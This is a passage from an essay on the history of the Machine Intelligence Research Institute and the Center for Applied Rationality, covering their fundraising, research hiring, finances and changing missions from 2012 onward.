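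As evidence it offered a workshop held on 11–18 November 2012. The participants were Yudkowsky, Christiano and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They studied a problem of self-reference. In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski had proved that a formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it could then form a sentence that asserts its own falsehood. The four found that much of the problem disappears if the system gives each sentence a probability. Such a system can describe its own probabilities to any desired accuracy, though never exactly.

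The institute cared about this because an AI that rewrites itself has to judge whether it can trust its own reasoning, and a related result, Löb's theorem, makes this difficult. The workshop's method might help with that problem too, but MIRI (2013) noted that nobody had tried it yet. The participants thought their week's work was worth one to three papers.

The week's success was an odd argument for hiring, because only Yudkowsky was on the institute's staff. The other three had helped get the result while working or studying elsewhere. Bárász was also one of the eight donors who provided the matching funds for the winter appeal.

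### The appeals of 2012

In the summer of 2012 the institute was still raising money for both rationality work and research. Donors gave $150,000 in July, and a group of backers matched it, for a total of $300,000. In the August newsletter, Muehlhauser thanked them for helping to "finish launching CFAR" and to begin building a larger research team. He also admitted to MIRI's subscribers that the institute was a bit behind where he had hoped it would be, largely because "we've poured so much into launching CFAR". He was pleased with what CFAR had become, but his explanation is the clearest evidence that the rationality work was competing with the institute's other plans.

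The winter appeal asked donors to support the institute's research programme. Backers would match up to $115,000, and CFAR would hold its own drive. The institute first set a deadline of 5 January 2013. By its January newsletter, it had raised $93,000 and extended the deadline to the 20th. It met the goal, for a total of $230,000, according to MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge a Success!* (2013), which described the money as being for "our operations in 2013" rather than for research. Research and operations overlap, and with most of the Summit money set aside, ordinary donors had to cover the office and the administrative staff.

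Donors could now fund the workshops or the AI research without funding both. MIRI reported that people who had been funding it for its rationality work switched to CFAR "as planned".

The two organisations did not treat each other as rivals for this money. MIRI finished its next winter drive three weeks early and told anyone still choosing between them to give to CFAR, which it called its "child organization" (*Winter 2013 Fundraiser Completed!*, 2013).

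MIRI's donations grew after the split. In the year from March 2013 they were about 75% higher than in the year before, but most of the rise came from Jed McCaleb's $525,000 gift of XRP. Without it, donations would have grown by less than a fifth. The comparison between the two years is also unreliable, as Muehlhauser warned, because the 2012 figures include gifts meant for CFAR and leave out money that supporters spent on Summit tickets.

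### Karnofsky's criticism and Fox's verdict

Karnofsky, who had questioned the institute's staff for GiveWell in 2011, published a long criticism of it in May 2012. Much of the criticism dealt with the arguments for Friendly AI, but he also doubted that the institute was the right organisation to back. He saw a gap between its goals and its activities, since its core staff seemed to put more effort into LessWrong posts and rationality training than into AI theory. He also thought its people believed they were unusually rational without good evidence for it. He had a generally positive impression of Muehlhauser and the other new managers, but they had been there so briefly that he preferred to judge the institute by its record.

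Muehlhauser replied in July, acknowledging many problems with how the institute had been run and describing the improvements he was making. Some readers found the reply unsatisfying, and one summed it up as "yes we are bad but we will improve".

The institute's accounting improved, but this took years. After the institute told its donors about a theft, a reader reported that a friend studying accounting would never give to a charity without audited accounts. Muehlhauser answered that he was hiring a bookkeeper to get the books ready for an audit. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* links to accountants' reviews, a lighter kind of check, for 2012 to 2015, and to full audits only from 2016.

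The difficulty of measuring rationality complicated this dispute, as it had CFAR's early lessons. One commenter accepted that LessWrong readers were fairly good at avoiding the biases that psychologists test for, such as letting a random number influence an estimate, but doubted that such biases were anybody's biggest problem.

Karnofsky's response to Muehlhauser is more useful on focus than the original criticism. He wrote that the broader the institute's mission, the more impressive its team would have to be, and that an organisation with one narrow task could fairly easily find out whether anyone else was attempting it. By that standard the institute was right to shed its other programmes. But the board had ratified the plan to hand over rationality training about nine months before he published, and Singularity University had first approached the institute about the Summit in late 2011,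 so Karnofsky at most gave it another reason to go ahead.

Another reader asked how donors could know that they weren't "merely funding a bunch of movement-building leading to no real progress". Someone replied that movement-building was progress for this charity, because part of its job was to persuade people not to build dangerous AI. Yudkowsky said that anyone not convinced by his writings that he could find good mathematical problems to solve "should probably fund CFAR instead". He was already treating the split as a way for doubtful donors to stay involved.

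In February 2013, JoshuaFox considered the rationality work "highly successful" as a tactic for attracting smart, committed researchers and organisers, but "a distraction" as a strategy for saving humanity from AI. He congratulated the institute on having "got the point". His two judgements are consistent only if the institute had more or less finished recruiting, because if it still lacked researchers, finding them was part of its work.

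### Did the research grow?

MIRI decided what to research only after it had raised the money. It spent dozens of hours on planning between January and March 2013, with advice from more than twenty outsiders, and chose the mathematics of Friendly AI. MIRI (2013) justified the choice on practical grounds in its strategy for the year, arguing that mathematicians can take an interest in a clearly stated problem whether or not they share MIRI's worries, while research on AI strategy depends on assumptions that many academics reject. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on a draft of the November result within hours of MIRI posting it. MIRI also planned to do less public outreach, partly because groups at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to do more and had prestige that it could not match.

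The same strategy weakened the case for money that MIRI had made four months earlier, in December, when it told donors that researchers were there to be hired. MIRI now said it was "somewhat funding limited" in hiring, but that it might not hire any new mathematicians that year regardless. It preferred to run small workshops, at about $5,000 each, until it knew more about how to produce such research. This was sensible, and closer than the December appeal to what the November workshop had shown.

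The figures below come from Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research*, which republishes data from the charity's tax returns.

| | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $946,356 | $955,744 | $430,443 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 | $752,290 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 | $1,778,189 |
| 2014 | $1,127,845 | $947,787 | $2,186,119 |
| 2015 | $1,659,357 | $1,652,563 | $2,256,838 |

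Spending fell by almost half in 2013, when MIRI no longer had a conference to put on or a new charity to launch. It finished the year with a surplus of just over $1 million, which was more than it had spent that year. Part of the surplus came from the XRP, whose value was volatile, and part from the Summit sale. But MIRI had reserved most of the Summit money for hiring researchers, so it is very unlikely to have been short of money for that.

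MIRI hired slowly. At the end of 2013 it had five full-time employees, and Yudkowsky was the only researcher among them. Muehlhauser defended the ratio by arguing that people who can run an office are easier to find than people who can do Friendly AI research, so MIRI should have enough of them to keep the researchers free of paperwork. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares joined as researchers in April 2014, and Patrick LaVictoire joined in March 2015, bringing the number of researchers to four. All three had attended MIRI's workshops in 2013. Soares had prepared by working through several textbooks from a reading list on MIRI's website.

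The workshops also give a rough idea of how large the pool of researchers was. MIRI ran five in 2013, with 35 different participants. Fifteen had a PhD, but only three held a faculty post at the level of assistant professor or above, and Muehlhauser wanted more experienced people. MIRI had expected its old community to supply researchers, yet about half of the 23 promising applicants who attended were people with whom it had had little or no contact. (Some of them may have been reading LessWrong for years, so this does not show that the movement-building had failed to reach them.)

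In MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), Muehlhauser wrote that the organisation had started 2014 "with very few people available to do the work". This is hard to reconcile with the December 2012 claim that many qualified researchers were ready to be hired. Because of the shortage, MIRI put most of its research effort that year into attracting newcomers. It published a guide to its research and a technical agenda, and it supported 14 local MIRIx groups where mathematicians and computer scientists could study its problems. The programme still grew more slowly than Muehlhauser had wanted, mainly, he said, because MIRI had too few staff to launch new recruiting efforts. Fundraising also fell far short of its target, but he thought MIRI had been right to put recruiting first.

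Muehlhauser credited McCaleb's gift with letting the research programme "jump forward more quickly" than he had planned, so the December argument was partly right about money, though it was too optimistic about people.

MIRI's research output clearly increased. It put out ten technical papers and reports in 2013, seven of them very short, and 14 in 2014. Muehlhauser thought it had published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all its earlier years together. He added that Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress between 2000 and 2012, most of which he had not written up. The comparison is therefore a better measure of publishing than of discovery.

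The share of the money that went to research is harder to determine. MIRI's tax return for 2014 lists $418,511 (44% of expenses) under programmes, which include outreach, and $480,755 under management. The management figure includes nearly $108,000 in legal fees and almost all the rent for an office where researchers also worked, so it makes spending on research look smaller than it was.

After MIRI cut back on movement-building for AI safety, others did this work and reached more people, as MIRI had guessed they would. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which Muehlhauser called the best summary of the problem MIRI existed to solve, and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk raised the subject in the newspapers.

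### CFAR turns back to AI

MIRI and CFAR continued to cooperate after separating their finances. MIRI gave CFAR $20,000 in 2014 and again helped to sponsor the SPARC summer camp. From 7 to 26 July 2015 CFAR ran the MIRI Summer Fellows programme, according to Timelines Wiki. Open Philanthropy, a funder that Karnofsky later led, understood that the programme had been "relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI". It was otherwise cool about CFAR, doubting its management and seeing only limited improvement over two years. Through the fellows programme, CFAR was again finding researchers for MIRI, which was the institute's original aim for rationality training.

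In December 2016 Salamon wrote two LessWrong posts about CFAR's new focus on AI safety. The second also discussed what people had valued in CFAR's "cause neutrality", its practice of teaching reasoning without favouring any one cause. The new focus left less choice for any donor who had chosen CFAR to avoid funding AI work.

Galef stepped down as CFAR's president at about the same time and started a project to help decision-makers reason better. The project began under CFAR, and Salamon promised that it would "not have opinions on AI".

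CFAR held a workshop for MIRI's researchers in November 2017. In February 2018, MIRI and CFAR ran the first of their joint AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops. The workshops combined exercises similar to CFAR's with discussion of when advanced AI might arrive, what technical problems it would pose and how researchers might approach them. Seven more followed that year, and many in 2019.

People moved between the organisations too. In 2022 Salamon was both CFAR's president and a member of MIRI's board, and Duncan Sabien, who had left CFAR by 2019, was on MIRI's payroll. The two charities kept separate accounts, but their purposes were hard to tell apart.

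### Where the two organisations stand

CFAR stopped holding workshops in June 2020 because of the pandemic, a few months after Open Philanthropy gave it a final grant of $375,000. It called the break a sabbatical and later tried out individual coaching. Its programme fees fell from $306,313 in 2017 to $12,552 in 2023, according to ProPublica.

Yet CFAR's total revenue in 2023 was $9.1 million, sixteen times what it had been ten years earlier. Much of its payroll now went to a different group of people. The 2023 return lists eight "team leads", among them Oliver Habryka, Ben Pace, Raymond Arnold and Ruben Bloom, who earned about $1.7 million between them. Salamon earned $23,482. The return does not describe the teams' work, but these four are known for running LessWrong. In 2011 the Singularity Institute had intended to hand over its courses to a new charity and keep cultivating LessWrong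 as a source of recruits, but by 2023 that charity, CFAR, was employing the people who ran LessWrong.

MIRI continued to treat research as its main work for about a decade, and its spending grew to $7.7 million by 2020, eleven times the 2013 figure. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, however, it expected policy and communications to rank above research from then on. When it told supporters about this, one asked how confident it was that an organisation built for basic research could make a difference in policy. Critics in 2012 had nearly the opposite concern, that it did too much besides research.

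MIRI's stated purpose has hardly changed. It is still to ensure that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact, which is broad enough to cover lobbying as well as mathematics. The name now fits less well, and "research" is the least accurate word in it.

MIRI is also spending its savings. According to its *Form 990* (2025), it took in $1.5 million in 2024 and spent $6.5 million, leaving net assets of $15.2 million, enough for about three more years at that rate. An anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum has since become one of its largest donors, giving at least $500,000 in 2026. Malo Bourgon, its programme manager when Yudkowsky was its only full-time researcher, now runs MIRI.
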